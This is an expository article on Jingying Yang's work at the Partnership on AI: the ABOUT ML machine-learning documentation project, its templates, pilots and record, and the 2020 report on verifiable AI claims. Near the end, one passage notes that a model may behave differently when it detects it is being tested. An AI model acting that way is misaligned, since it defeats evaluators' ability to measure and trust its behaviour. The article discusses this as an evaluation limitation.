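# Jingying Yang on documentation, transparency and verifiable claims in AI development

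## Who Jingying Yang is and what can be attributed to Yang

Jingying Yang was the first program lead of ABOUT ML, a project to make written documentation a normal part of building machine learning systems, computer systems that learn their behaviour from data. The name stands for Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine learning Lifecycles. The Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit coalition of technology companies, civil society groups and academic bodies, launched the project in April 2019. Yang wrote a short paper about it that year with Deborah Raji, then a research fellow at PAI, and gave a talk on it in December at NeurIPS, a large annual AI conference. In 2020 Yang and 58 others co-wrote a report on how outsiders might check the claims that AI developers make about their own work.

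Nearly all of this was group work. The public record of Yang as an individual is small: one solo talk, one paper with a co-author, a place in a long author list, and a few brief credits from organisations that Yang worked with or for.

### Career

The fullest account of Yang's career is a two-sentence speaker's biography for Yang's December 2019 talk, *ML system documentation for transparency and responsible AI development*, which gives no dates. Before PAI, Yang was a management consultant at Bain & Company, worked on health care policy for the state of Massachusetts, and worked in product operations at Lyft. At PAI, Yang was a program lead on the research team, with projects on safety, fairness, transparency and accountability. All were multistakeholder projects, in which companies, researchers, civil society groups and the people affected by a technology each had a formal part in writing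 the shared rules.

ABOUT ML is the only one of these projects that the biography names. Another was probably the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI systems failing or doing harm. The contributors' list on its *About* page credits Yang and Christine Custis, a PAI colleague, with significant contributions to the database's early stages through their PAI roles.

None of Yang's earlier jobs was in machine learning research, but this mattered less because other people had already done much of the research that ABOUT ML drew on. According to the Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Origin Story*, Yang and other staff members planned how to engage all the interested parties, with the aim of making it an industry norm to document every machine learning system built and deployed. Planning of this kind is closer to operations and policy than to computer science.

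### The Partnership on AI

PAI was founded in 2016. According to its *Transparency and Governance* page, its initial funding came from multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. By the end of 2019, when Yang was there, it had over 100 partner organisations in 13 countries. The *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) describes them as technology companies, start-ups, civil society groups, and academic and research institutions. PAI announced fourteen new partners in September and October 2026.

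The Partnership on AI (PAI) is not a regulator, so companies can ignore its recommendations without breaking the law. On its *About Us* page, PAI says it brings people together, turns what they know into guidance, and then works to "drive adoption in practice". In 2019, for example, PAI published a report on the software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It found the tools immature and called for them to meet baseline requirements before courts went on using them, but courts were free to ignore the report. ABOUT ML's recommendations were not binding either, so a large part of Yang's job must have been persuasion.

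Several of the companies that ABOUT ML was meant to persuade also funded the Partnership on AI (PAI) and sat on its board. PAI's *Meet the Team* page, which is undated but later than Yang's time as program lead, lists thirteen directors, seven of them from the original corporate funders. In response to the worry that funders could control its work, PAI says that it treats its main corporate funding as charitable contributions without conditions tied to particular projects, and that partners may "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate" what it decides. These are PAI's own statements of policy, so they don't settle how much influence the funders had in practice. However, a body that wants large companies to change how their engineers work does need those companies to take part.

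### Documentation and its templates

In machine learning, documentation means a written record of how people built a system, what it is for, how it performs and where it fails. The word also covers the process of producing that record. Raji and Yang (2019), in *ABOUT ML*, compare the record to a nutrition label. Some documentation is for colleagues inside the company and can be long, while some is for customers, auditors and the public.

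Three templates were already in circulation when ABOUT ML began, and they differ mainly in what they describe.

- A datasheet describes a dataset, including where the data came from. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2018, taking their model from the data sheets of the electronics industry. Raji and Yang note that it can run to more than ten pages of prose and graphs.
- A model card describes a trained model, meaning the system that results once a computer has learned from a dataset. It covers the model's intended use and its performance, often on a single page. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, Raji among them, published the idea in 2019.
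- A FactSheet describes a whole AI service, which may contain several models. Researchers at IBM proposed it in 2018, borrowing from the declarations in which suppliers in other industries vouch that a product meets a standard.

Yang invented none of these, and the idea of bringing them together at the Partnership on AI (PAI) also came from others. According to PAI, Hanna Wallach, who had worked on datasheets, and Mitchell, who had worked on model cards, approached it and suggested that it carry the work forward. Francesca Rossi and Kush Varshney of IBM made a similar proposal. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft helped make the case for a single programme uniting the various templates. Yang's part began after that, with the plan for turning a handful of research proposals into practices that ordinary companies would follow.

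On its page about the project's origins, the Partnership on AI (PAI) thanks Yang as one of six people who were "instrumental in the foundations of the work", along with Wallach, Mitchell, Gebru, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Lassana Magassa. That credit does not extend to the wording of the project's first draft guidance. Raji and Alice Xiang, who led PAI's research on fairness, transparency and accountability, were its PAI editors.

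### The NeurIPS talk

Yang's only solo statement on AI is a talk given in a twenty-minute slot at the NeurIPS workshop on AI for Social Good in Vancouver on 14 December 2019. SlidesLive has a recording, *ML system documentation for transparency and responsible AI development* (2019), but no transcript, so the only written record of the talk is a three-sentence abstract.

In the abstract, Yang presents ABOUT ML as one large effort to put ethical principles for AI into practice, and names the Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of such principles. PAI would first gather the existing research and open it to public discussion, among its partners and more widely. That work would lead to resources to help more organisations run small-scale pilots of documentation. PAI would help turn practices into industry norms only after the pilots and research had shown which ones worked best.

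Putting norms last makes sense given what was known at the time. Raji and Yang wrote in 2019 that there was no consensus on which documentation practices worked best, or even a clear understanding of what basic information a developer should disclose. A standard fixed that year would have been a guess. The drawback of going slowly is that a company can stay at the pilot stage indefinitely, and the abstract doesn't mention anything that would move it along.

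Yang's reference to the Montreal Declaration should not be given much weight. The organisers of AI for Social Good had adopted the declaration as the list of ethical requirements for the track in which Yang spoke, and had invited work on engineering processes "implementing the values of the Montreal Declaration". Yang's abstract uses almost the same words. Raji and Yang do not mention the declaration in their paper, where they discuss AI principles in general and transparency in particular. Most likely Yang was fitting the project to the audience, as is normal for an invited talk.

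PAI's staff gave a fuller version of the reasoning in the Partnership on AI's *Join PAI at NeurIPS 2019* (2019), a preview published three weeks before the talk. Roughly, they argue that to document all of its systems, a company has to change its workflows, set aside time and money, and get managers to agree, not just ask its engineers to fill in a form. It can then use the resulting internal processes for other ethical principles too. Documentation would therefore be worthwhile even to someone who cares more about, for example, fairness than transparency.

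This argument is plausible, and probably the most ambitious claim anyone made for ABOUT ML in connection with the talk. It was also a forecast about a project that was eight months old. A company could presumably adopt a template without changing its workflows much. The preview is credited only to "PAI Staff", so it is unclear whether Yang put the point this way in the talk.

Even in the talk, Yang was speaking as a program lead about the employer's own project, and the abstract ends with a promise of an overview of the work so far and ways to get involved. The talk is good evidence of how Yang explained ABOUT ML in public, but weaker evidence of what Yang privately thought of the project's chances.

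### The joint works

Raji and Yang marked their 2019 paper "Equal contribution", and neither says who wrote which part, so it is safest to credit its claims to both. Two of its ideas have a stronger link to Yang because they also appear in Yang's solo talk. The first is that documentation is both an artifact (the document) and a process (the steps people go through to make it). Raji and Yang define it this way in the paper, and Yang subtitled the talk "a process and an artifact". The second is the aim of turning best practices into industry norms. These two are the best candidates for views that Yang held and was willing to put forward alone.

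The 2020 report is much harder to use as evidence of Yang's views. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) sets out ways for AI developers to back their claims with evidence that others can check. Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jasmine Wang, Haydn Belfield and Gretchen Krueger led the work and are responsible for all of it. For the other 54 authors, including Yang, "inclusion as author does not imply endorsement of all aspects of the report", according to a note on the first page. Someone could become an author by writing, doing research or reviewing a section.

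According to a separate note on that page, the remaining 54 authors are listed "roughly in order of contribution". Yang is eighth overall and third in that group, after Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto and Heidy Khlaaf of the firm Adelard. Yang therefore seems to have contributed substantially, but the order is only a rough guide to how much each person contributed and doesn't show what Yang did.

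The report's appendix on how the group worked helps only a little in identifying Yang's contribution. The project began in earnest at a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, the month PAI launched ABOUT ML. Yang was one of 35 people there, some of whom went on to help write the report. Experts drafted the subsections in their areas, and the group then revised them heavily. Brundage and colleagues do not name the drafters, and they admit that with so many authors it was hard to ensure that everyone fully supported all of the content.

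Attendance at the workshop doesn't show that Yang helped form the report's central idea, either. The workshop was about trust in AI development generally. The focus on verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough to be shown false, came later, during the writing, partly because outside reviewers pushed for a smaller scope.

Yang may have written the passage on sharing reports of AI incidents, given the work on the AI Incident Database, but nothing in the report confirms this. Three other authors who attended the workshop (Peter Eckersley, Brian Tse and Lisa Dyer) also gave PAI as an affiliation, and any of them might have brought PAI's experience to the text. The recommendations can therefore be attributed in full to the five lead authors, but to Yang only as a substantial contributor to a joint work.

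### After 2020

Yang was still affiliated with PAI when the report came out in April 2020. On 14 April 2021, Custis, rather than Yang, set out the project's plans in *Operationalizing AI Ethics Through Documentation* (Custis, 2021). The Partnership on AI's undated staff page lists Custis as head of ABOUT ML and does not list Yang. No source found for this report gives a date for Yang's departure or contains a later public statement by Yang on AI.

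## The 2019 paper's case for documenting machine learning systems

Raji and Yang presented their paper at a workshop on human-centric machine learning at NeurIPS 2019. They argue that AI systems can do harm because developers fail to pass on what they know, and that organisations say they support transparency but have no shared way to practise it. The weakest step in their argument is the last, that documentation is a simple place to start and takes few resources.

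### From missing details to written records

Raji and Yang argue that when developers don't spell out certain details, people "at times" misuse a system without knowing it, misread its results, and struggle to hold anyone accountable.

*Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence for this. The researchers interviewed people working on machine learning products and then surveyed 267 more. Of the respondents who answered a question about tools to help data collectors and model developers communicate, 52% said such tools would be very or extremely useful. The researchers found respondents through their contacts and online forums, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the industry.

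In the same survey, about half of respondents (51%) said it was at least "very" accurate that their teams often discovered serious issues only after release. A developer can't pass on a detail that nobody on the team has noticed, so better communication would prevent only some of the harm.

To show that organisations already care about transparency, Raji and Yang cite a collection of 50 statements of AI principles, 47 of which (94%) "explicitly mention transparency". This is weaker evidence than it looks. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu described the project behind the collection in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), when the collection held 27 statements. They counted a statement as covering a topic if it contained any of the topic's keywords or a close relative of one, and the keywords for transparency included "predictable", "audit" and "trace". If the later count used the same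 method, a statement could be among the 47 only because it promised predictable products.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, got a similar result, finding transparency in 73 of 84 guidelines (87%), but they also counted terms such as explainability and communication. (Raji and Yang add a figure of 88% from another survey, but the only source they cite is Jobin and colleagues, where 88% is the share of guidelines issued after 2016. It may be a slip.)

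The guidelines also disagree about what to disclose. Jobin and colleagues found calls to publish source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, its possible impact, and investments in AI. This disagreement supports the second half of the step, that organisations have no common practice. It also means that a company that professes transparency commits itself to very little, and that the word's popularity is not evidence that documents change what companies do. A review by a Brazilian team, published after the paper, found that most guidelines still offered no practical way to carry out their principles, according to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*.

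Raji and Yang call documentation "far more accessible, inexpensive and simple" than many of the technical methods for making models fairer, and say it can fit into existing workflows. They see a shift towards documentation in American credit law, European data protection law and Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and in engineering practice at IBM, Microsoft and Google.

Filling in a form plausibly takes less work than redesigning a model, but Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, who proposed datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), wrote in a January 2020 revision that datasheets "will necessarily impose overhead" and that organisations would have to modify their workflows to make time for them. They also warned that a datasheet could expose a company to legal risk, for instance by giving away proprietary information. PAI's own staff had made much the same point about workflows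 a few weeks before the conference. Documentation can fit into existing work, but a large part of the effort is changing workflows to accommodate it.

### A document and a process

The paper's central idea is the distinction between the artifact (the finished document) and the process of producing it. Raji and Yang think the process is valuable in itself because it prompts the team to consider ethical implications at every stage and to take the steps needed to understand the system's capabilities, limitations and risks.

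A document helps when the developers know something the users don't. If the developers don't know it either, only the process of documenting the system can help, by making them find out.

Gebru and colleagues, who designed datasheets, advise a team to read all the questions before collecting any data, while it can still change its plans. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they oppose automating the work because the team would then not have to think through the answers. When they tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies, they found that teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in their own section, so they spread these questions across the stages of building a dataset.

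The documentation process is hard to see from outside, because a team that spent weeks debating its answers and a team that wrote them on the last afternoon could produce similar documents.

Raji and Yang also distinguish external documents from internal ones. External documents are supposed to earn trust and reduce misuse. Outside reporting standards also give employees an argument to use when they ask their managers for more time and money for ethics. Internal documents help teams working on different parts of a system understand each other. They also show employees what their work contributes to, so that anyone who objects to the end product has a chance to say so.

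In later guidance, the Partnership on AI recommends producing both internal and external versions of the documentation, with more detail in the internal version and less sensitive information in the external one. That is sensible, but it gives less detail to outside readers, who have the most reason to be suspicious.

### What the templates shared and who was missing

By late 2019, teams that wanted to document their work had a confusing choice of templates. Raji and Yang found one-page model cards, much longer datasheets, and labels made of symbols and charts. Some templates covered only one field, such as language processing, or one component, such as the dataset.

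Despite these differences, two concerns recurred: where the training and test data came from, and what the system was for. A team that writes down its objectives at the start can check later whether it has drifted from them. Raji and Yang also mention a suggestion that declaring intended uses could give a developer legal grounds to restrict misuse by others.

They were more critical of who had written the templates. Civil rights organisations and governments had often not been involved, although both have specific expectations of transparency. No one had recorded what people affected by deployed systems wanted to see reported. Most corporate contributions came from large multinational technology companies, so little was known about what documentation a firm with fewer engineers could manage.

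This is one of the better points in the paper, because whoever writes the questions also decides what a team can leave out without appearing to hide anything. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's system for sorting visa applications, similarly describes templates as carrying assumptions about risk and evidence that limit which aspects of a system anyone evaluates. PAI planned to bring in the missing groups through a steering committee and panels of people whom such projects usually overlook.

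### An invented example: scoring loans

In this invented example, a bank builds a model to score applications for personal loans from 0 to 100. It trains the model on 40,000 of its past loans and tests it on another 10,000, of which 9,000 were repaid. The questions are slightly reworded from the appendix to version 0 of the Partnership on AI's ABOUT ML guidance (*Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine learning Lifecycles*). The appendix compiles questions from published templates without merging them into one list.

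| Question | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| What is the intended use of the output? | To help loan officers decide on personal loans to existing customers. |
| Is the sample representative of the larger set? | Yes. It is a random sample of all the personal loans we made from 2014 to 2018. |
| Does the dataset identify any subpopulations? | Yes, by age. About 5% of borrowers were under 25. |
| What is the decision threshold, and how does the model perform? | A score of 60 passes. The model would have rejected 900 of the 9,000 test borrowers who repaid (10%). Among those under 25, it would have rejected 100 of 400 (25%). |
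| When did you last update the model? | March 2019. |

Suppose an online lender buys the model in 2021 to score students applying for their first credit card. Anyone at the lender who read these answers would see that the bank built the model for a different product and for customers it already knew, that the data contained few young people, and that the model rejected a quarter of the young borrowers who would have repaid. They would also see that the model was two years out of date. This is the kind of misuse Raji and Yang have in mind, where the developer knows something the user needs to know.

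The bank's team had to calculate the model's errors by age to report them, and might never have done so otherwise. It could then have tried to fix the model before selling it.

But the answer about representativeness is misleading, even though it is honest. The bank has repayment records only for people it lent money to. If its loan officers used to turn down good applicants from certain neighbourhoods, those people are missing from the data, and nobody can tell from the test results how the model would treat them. The bank took the "larger set" in the question to mean the loans it had made. A sceptical colleague might have suggested everyone who applied, but the form doesn't require the bank to consult one.

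Readers could miss other problems too. The bank could raise the threshold to 75 and forget to update the document. A landlord could obtain the scores and use them to screen tenants. The stated purpose would make clear that this was wrong, but readers couldn't tell from the document that it was happening. A rejected applicant could learn from the document how often the model makes mistakes, but not whether it made one in their case.

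The bank could also have picked a flattering test. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) lists credit applications among the high-stakes uses of AI. It warns that suppliers may choose conditions that "present the service in a favorable light", and calls for standard tests for that reason. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) says that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and recommends using cards alongside other tools such as outside audits. Gebru and colleagues say that datasheets are not meant to verify what a dataset contains.

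### Seeing a system and controlling it

Even a complete and truthful document might not achieve much. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, argue that people who call for transparency often assume that seeing a system is enough to understand it, and that understanding it is enough to govern it. They set out ten limitations of this ideal, and several apply to documentation. Disclosure may change nothing if the organisation is powerful enough to ignore the embarrassment. A company can bury the important facts under a mass of unimportant ones. Individuals have to find, interpret and act on the information themselves. And because systems keep changing, a disclosure describes only one moment, as with the bank's threshold.

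Ananny and Crawford argue that an algorithmic system also includes the people and institutions around the code, so looking inside any one part of it is not enough. The loan example supports this, since the missing applicants resulted from how loan officers behaved before the model existed.

Raji and Yang acknowledge this objection in their list of remaining challenges, where they cite the article and mention "inherent known limitations to transparency as a mechanism for trust". They give it half a sentence and do not reply to it, and the rest of the list does little to answer it.

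Security and intellectual property, the next items on the list, are reasons to disclose less. Ananny and Crawford worry that disclosing more would still not be enough. A company could solve both problems, publish everything, and still be just as hard to hold to account.

The lack of agreement on what makes a system transparent is more relevant. With an agreed minimum, a reader could at least tell a full account from a sparse one, and a company would find it harder to bury the main facts. In September 2025, the American standards agency NIST was still working on a standard for documenting datasets and models, and its *Extended Outline* (2025) sought comment on which parts of the templates should be required and which only recommended. Even a settled standard would establish only that a company had disclosed enough, and would not give anyone the power to act on what they read.

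Another part of the paper supports a better reply. The objection is mostly about outsiders who read the document, so it weakens the case for the document more than the case for the process of writing it. If the bank's team discovers the 25% error rate and is willing to fix the model, applicants benefit whether or not any outsider reads the document.

Who reads the documentation also matters. Kemper and Kolkman (2018), in *Transparent to whom*, conclude that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. Raji and Yang say documentation should serve external auditors and procurement departments, among others, and these are more promising readers than the general public. A procurement department has staff who can ask difficult questions, and it can refuse to buy, while a rejected loan applicant can do neither. Mitchell and colleagues hope that such applicants could use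 a model card to pursue remedies, but they would need a court, regulator or complaints office willing to act on it.

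## How ABOUT ML was run and what it produced

PAI announced ABOUT ML on 25 April 2019 and published the first draft of its guidance, version 0, that July. The idea came from outside researchers, Yang helped plan the project, and Raji and Xiang edited the draft.

In its launch announcement, the Partnership on AI (2019) wrote that it would not count any recommendation as a best practice until it had "a large body of evidence" that the recommendation worked. PAI followed much of its planned drafting procedure but finished version 1 well over a year late. By 2024 it had run three small pilots, which fell far short of the evidence it had said it would require.

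### From draft to release

Version 0 mostly summarised published research. It also laid out eight phases of work. The Partnership on AI would study the research and what companies already did, design pilots, run them, collect the data and revise. It would then turn practices with enough evidence into best practices and spread those as industry norms. Within each phase, it planned to repeat a cycle of comment and revision modelled on how engineers write internet standards.

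Anyone could comment on a draft or propose changes, as often as they liked. PAI recruited a steering committee of about 30 people from its partner organisations to meet one to three times a year, go through the comments in batches and guide the revision. PAI planned to stop taking comments on version 0 on 14 September 2019, two weeks before the committee's first meeting.

In *How ABOUT ML Taps Collective Wisdom* (2019), Yang appealed for comments two days before that deadline. Yang argued that working out best practices for AI ethics can be too much for one organisation, and that even competitors can share the work. Besides the NeurIPS talk, Yang's solo statements about ABOUT ML include this post and another from January 2020.

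The committee was to approve each release by "rough consensus". The term comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, and Raji and Yang cite a 2014 essay on it by Pete Resnick. Instead of counting votes, whoever chairs an IETF discussion judges whether the group has properly considered each serious objection. If it has, the work can go ahead even though the objectors are still unhappy. Even a large majority can't override an objection that the group hasn't properly considered.

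PAI borrowed the IETF's approach fairly loosely. It wrote that the committee would "vote" to approve releases, though the IETF tries to avoid voting. PAI also chose its committee, whereas anyone can join an IETF working group. Engineers who disagree about an internet standard can often build it and see whether two machines exchange data. ABOUT ML had no such quick test, and the pilots that were supposed to fill that role were years away.

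The Partnership on AI (PAI) lists 35 advisers on its project page, of whom 15 worked for companies such as Google, Apple and IBM. Most of the others came from universities, research institutes and advocacy groups. PAI invited them as professionals, not for any personal experience of being affected by a model, such as being refused a loan.

### What the Diverse Voices panels added

To hear from people with that sort of experience, PAI turned to one of its partners, the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington. The lab had developed a method called Diverse Voices in 2015 for policy documents that are nearly finished but still open to change.

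The organisers first choose a few groups whom the technology is likely to affect and policymakers seldom consult. For each panel, they recruit at least three people, who are either members of the group or people close to them, such as relatives and advocates. Each panel reads the draft and then meets separately for about 90 minutes. The panel spends most of that time on the wording, discussing what is missing and what mistakes a policymaker could make by following the text as written. The organisers then sort the comments into themes, match them to particular passages and send the authors a memo. Panel members see the revised version before publication.

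In an earlier trial, the lab showed a strategy document on automated vehicles to young people, people who don't drive and people on extremely low incomes, who found significant shortcomings in it. A committee of specialists could also have spotted some of these, but people who don't drive have more reason to look for them.

One of ABOUT ML's panels consisted of people who buy IT systems for their organisations. Partnership on AI's *Appendix B* reproduces the invitation, which offered them $200 for four to six hours of work to read the draft, attend a two-hour meeting and check the revised text. The panel was due to meet on 15 November 2019. The organisers asked members to bring criticisms of the document and stories to illustrate their points. Buyers were a sensible choice because they can turn down a badly documented product, although they aren't an obviously excluded group.

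PAI planned to incorporate the panels' changes just before a release, which would have made it harder for the committee to weaken them. Version 1 did not quite follow that plan. The first panels met in late 2019, and according to Partnership on AI's *About This Document and Version Numbering*, the committee reconvened on 13 April 2021 to "review and refine" the text. The panels could advise on the wording but could not block a release.

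### Version 1 and the missing templates

| Step | Planned for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | July 2019 | July 2019 |
| First Diverse Voices panels | October to December 2019 | Late 2019 |
| Version 1 | Early 2020 | Mid-2021 |
| Pilots | 2020 | First completed in 2022, third run in 2023 |
| Playbook of templates and guides | Late 2021 onwards | PAI was still planning a template in 2024 |

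In January 2020, Yang still expected version 1 within months and pilots later that year (*Bridging AI Principles to Practice with ABOUT ML*, 2020). The planned outputs were templates, a database of questions for different kinds of system, and a guide to starting and expanding a documentation pilot.

The post is also the best record in writing of Yang's own case for the project. Yang pointed out that people who try to uphold AI principles inside companies often get no reward for it and may burn out. Documentation could help by making a team consider a question at the right moment. If a team has to state on a form, before it collects any data, whether people have consented to be in the dataset, it can still get their consent. Its options are different once it has trained the model. Yang also argued that the incentives, reviews and management support that documentation needs could later serve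 other ethics work. PAI's staff had made that argument before the NeurIPS talk, and in the post Yang made it alone.

By April 2021 Christine Custis was presenting the project's plans, and version 1 had still not been released. Custis said it would come "in the coming months" and that a Playbook of templates and guides would start to appear later that year, with pilots to follow. The change of program lead probably slowed the project, though it may not explain much of the delay.

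Version 1.0 of what PAI now called the Reference Document came out in mid-2021. It added responses to public comments, the results of a working session with PAI's partners, and the panels' feedback. Its text describes the committee's vote as still to come, so it is unclear whether the committee had formally approved it by then.

Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Resources Library*, last updated on 7 September 2021, was meant to make the guidance easier to use. Much of it was advice on how to read the Reference Document, and templates were still to come. The *ABOUT ML Foundational Resource* points external auditors to a compiled list of documentation questions, and suggests that lay users and members of low-income communities skim the document and read the boxes of definitions.

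Version 1.0 also adopted the order of priorities that the steering committee had recommended. Companies would first document systems for internal oversight, then adapt the results for outsiders. PAI would try to spread the practice across the industry only after that. This order is practical, because a company can't publish records it doesn't keep, but a company could stop after the first step and adapt nothing for outsiders.

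### The three pilots

*ABOUT ML in Practice* (Chang, 2023) describes the first pilot, with Biologit, an Irish start-up whose software collects drug safety information from medical journal articles. Biologit had written extensive documentation before launching its first product, using ABOUT ML's guidance among other sources. According to Partnership on AI's *Improving Documentation in Practice*, the team followed the guidelines meticulously but still had many questions about what it was documenting, why, and for whom. This is a fairly serious criticism of the guidelines, and PAI deserves credit for publishing it.

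PAI ran a series of online workshops with Biologit rather than writing new documents for it. The workshops covered the company's existing documentation process and what different readers needed. Participants also kept weekly diaries and answered a survey three times. One of them admitted that most documents were "created on an ad-hoc basis or often long after a release".

Afterwards Biologit wrote a specification of what it wanted to document, how, and for whom. Bruno Ohana, its chief technology officer, told a PAI meeting in 2022 that the documents were becoming "more targeted and more relevant". This is encouraging, but it is one executive's opinion, given at an event run by PAI, which had helped the company. It isn't evidence that Biologit's customers understood the product better or made fewer mistakes with it.

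The second pilot was with the Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the United Nations humanitarian office (OCHA). The centre runs a voluntary review of models that aid organisations use to predict crises. An organisation fills in a model card, and volunteers examine the model's technical quality and ethics. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023) reports a risk that organisations will leave out whatever reflects badly on them, so the staff who run the review may have to "pry". Organisations don't have to make the changes reviewers recommend.

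Four people at OCHA answered a survey halfway through. All four thought their existing documentation work helped them hand over knowledge, work together and earn users' trust, but only two thought it helped them consider fairness and bias issues they had not considered before. Four answers are too few to prove much, but Raji and Yang had valued the process mainly because it would prompt ethical reflection, and this was one of the benefits the fewest people reported.

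(PAI seems to have had documentation trouble of its own. The section on methods in the OCHA summary describes a six-person start-up preparing to launch a product. That fits Biologit and not a UN office with over a thousand staff, so PAI probably reused the text and forgot to change it.)

The third pilot took place in 2023 at Intuit, an American financial software company with more than 10,000 employees. *ABOUT ML in Practice* (Tanjaya, 2024) describes five workshops with four employees about a model that Intuit uses on tax documents. The records for this model were spread across Jira tickets, Slack, Google Docs, GitHub and programmers' notebooks. Other teams kept records in their own ways, and information about older models was harder to trace. The participants finished with an outline of their ideal model card. Intuit had also wanted to use documentation to comply with rules on risk, but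 PAI considered that outside the scope of the pilot, although compliance can give a company a reason to keep its records up to date.

*Documentation for Better Transparency* (Tanjaya, 2024), a summary of all three pilots, reports that participants often had trouble maintaining and updating their documents. They rated various demands of the work from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Time was rated high in every pilot, and effort was rated high at Biologit and OCHA. Direct financial costs, such as new software, were low or very low, although Tanjaya notes that an organisation also pays for its employees' time. Raji and Yang's description of documentation as inexpensive was therefore right about software but overlooked staff time.

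These lessons are useful, but they come from a handful of volunteers and rest mostly on what participants said about their own work. PAI did not compare teams that used its recommendations with teams that didn't. Tanjaya calls the Reference Document a collection of "best practices", but PAI published it before running any of the pilots, so it did not yet qualify for that term under the rule in the launch announcement.

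### Whether PAI still runs the project

ABOUT ML seems to have ended as a separate project, although PAI still works on documentation. In 2024 Tanjaya described the next phase as work on PAI's guidance for deploying foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. This work would include developing a template. PAI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* came out of this later phase. For it, PAI drew on more than 30 contributors and collected over 70 examples of how organisations record the effects of these models.

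The menu on PAI's website listed ABOUT ML among its areas of work in 2025 but not in 2026. The project's page was still online in August 2026, and it still listed designing pilots as a "goal for 2021".

### Whether documentation became the norm

For PAI's main study of how documentation works in practice, *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, Chang and Custis (2022) held semi-structured interviews with 24 practitioners from various kinds of organisation. They concluded that organisations need to decide why, how and what to document before documentation can work well. Biologit had a similar experience.

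The 24 interviews can show what gets in the way of documentation, but neither they nor the pilots can show how many companies document their systems. The pilots do give some reason to doubt that documentation was routine by 2023. Organisations that volunteer for a documentation pilot are probably keener than most, and even they struggled to keep their records current. Intuit, a large company, had good records for some models and poor ones for others, far short of PAI's aim of documenting every system built and deployed.

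Companies may end up documenting more because the law requires it. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to keep technical documentation. *TechOps* (2025) lists what it must contain, including the system's intended purpose, design, use of data, testing, performance and risk management, and plans for monitoring the system once it is on the market. Unlike ABOUT ML, the legal requirement does not depend on a company's goodwill, and it also covers the monitoring that the bank in the loan example could have neglected.

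Anyone who had worked on ABOUT ML would have recognised much of that list, but that isn't evidence that PAI influenced the Act. Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets already covered purpose, data and performance in 2018 and 2019, and lawmakers could have taken the ideas from them or from older rules on product safety. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before version 1 came out. Version 0 had been public for almost two years by then, so it may have had some influence, but nobody could separate that from the influence of the templates it summarised.

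The evidence of influence is better in the United States. According to Tanjaya, the White House cited the Reference Document in its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and praised it for helping to put principles into effect. The blueprint was not binding, so the citation shows that officials knew of ABOUT ML and approved of it, but not that any company changed its practices. Biologit is the clearest example of a company that did. It used the guidance to write its documents, then needed PAI's help to work out who they were for.

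## The 2020 report on verifiable claims and what became of its proposals

Ethical principles aren't binding, so a company can publish a list of them and ignore it, and outsiders usually lack the information to notice. Because of this, Brundage and colleagues proposed in April 2020 that developers instead make claims precise enough for other people to check, and gave ten recommendations for making such checks possible.

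Brundage and colleagues compare AI companies with aircraft manufacturers, which passengers trust because of the technology, laws and institutions that keep air travel safe, not because of the manufacturers' publicity about safety. They also worry about competition, since a developer that can't tell whether its rivals are being careful has a reason to be less careful itself.

The recommendations are fairly mild. Developers should "pilot" bounties and "share more information" about failures, and a task force should research options for audits. None of the ten is for a new law, although Brundage and colleagues write in their conclusion that regulation will be necessary. Two of the five lead authors and several of the other authors worked at OpenAI, which may partly explain why the recommendations are mild.

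### From a promise to a claim

The claim "Our system is safe" is too vague to disprove. Suppose a company instead claims that its chatbot gives a forbidden answer to fewer than 1% of prompts that ask how to make explosives. An outside tester draws 300 such prompts at random from a large collection, tries each independently, and gets no forbidden answers.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. For a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so a chatbot that failed 1% of the time would pass this test only about one time in twenty. Solving (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05 gives a failure rate of 0.99%, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. The result narrowly supports the company's claim. A single forbidden answer would have raised the bound to about 1.6%, and the company would have needed a longer test.

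Brundage and colleagues borrow a framework for laying out such reasoning, called Claims, Arguments and Evidence, from the nuclear and aviation industries. Here the claim is the sentence about 1%, and the evidence is the 300 results. The argument is the calculation plus several assumptions, for example that the collection resembles what people type and that the tester recognised any forbidden answers.

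Even if all the assumptions hold, the test leaves a lot unproved. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.5% meets the claim, but it would still give about 5,000 forbidden answers to a million such prompts. At that rate, someone who kept trying would have an even chance of success after about 140 attempts, and a skilled attacker would need fewer. The result also doesn't cover poisons, privacy or next month's version of the chatbot.

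A model might also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the AI developer's assessment of the dangers of its own models, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Where documentation fits

Brundage and colleagues cite Raji and Yang's paper twice, although documentation is not one of their ten recommendations. They cite it first in a survey of existing practices, as a route to greater transparency, and again when discussing audit trails. These are logs of the steps in building and running a system, like an aircraft's flight recorder. They suggest ABOUT ML as a model for people designing such logs.

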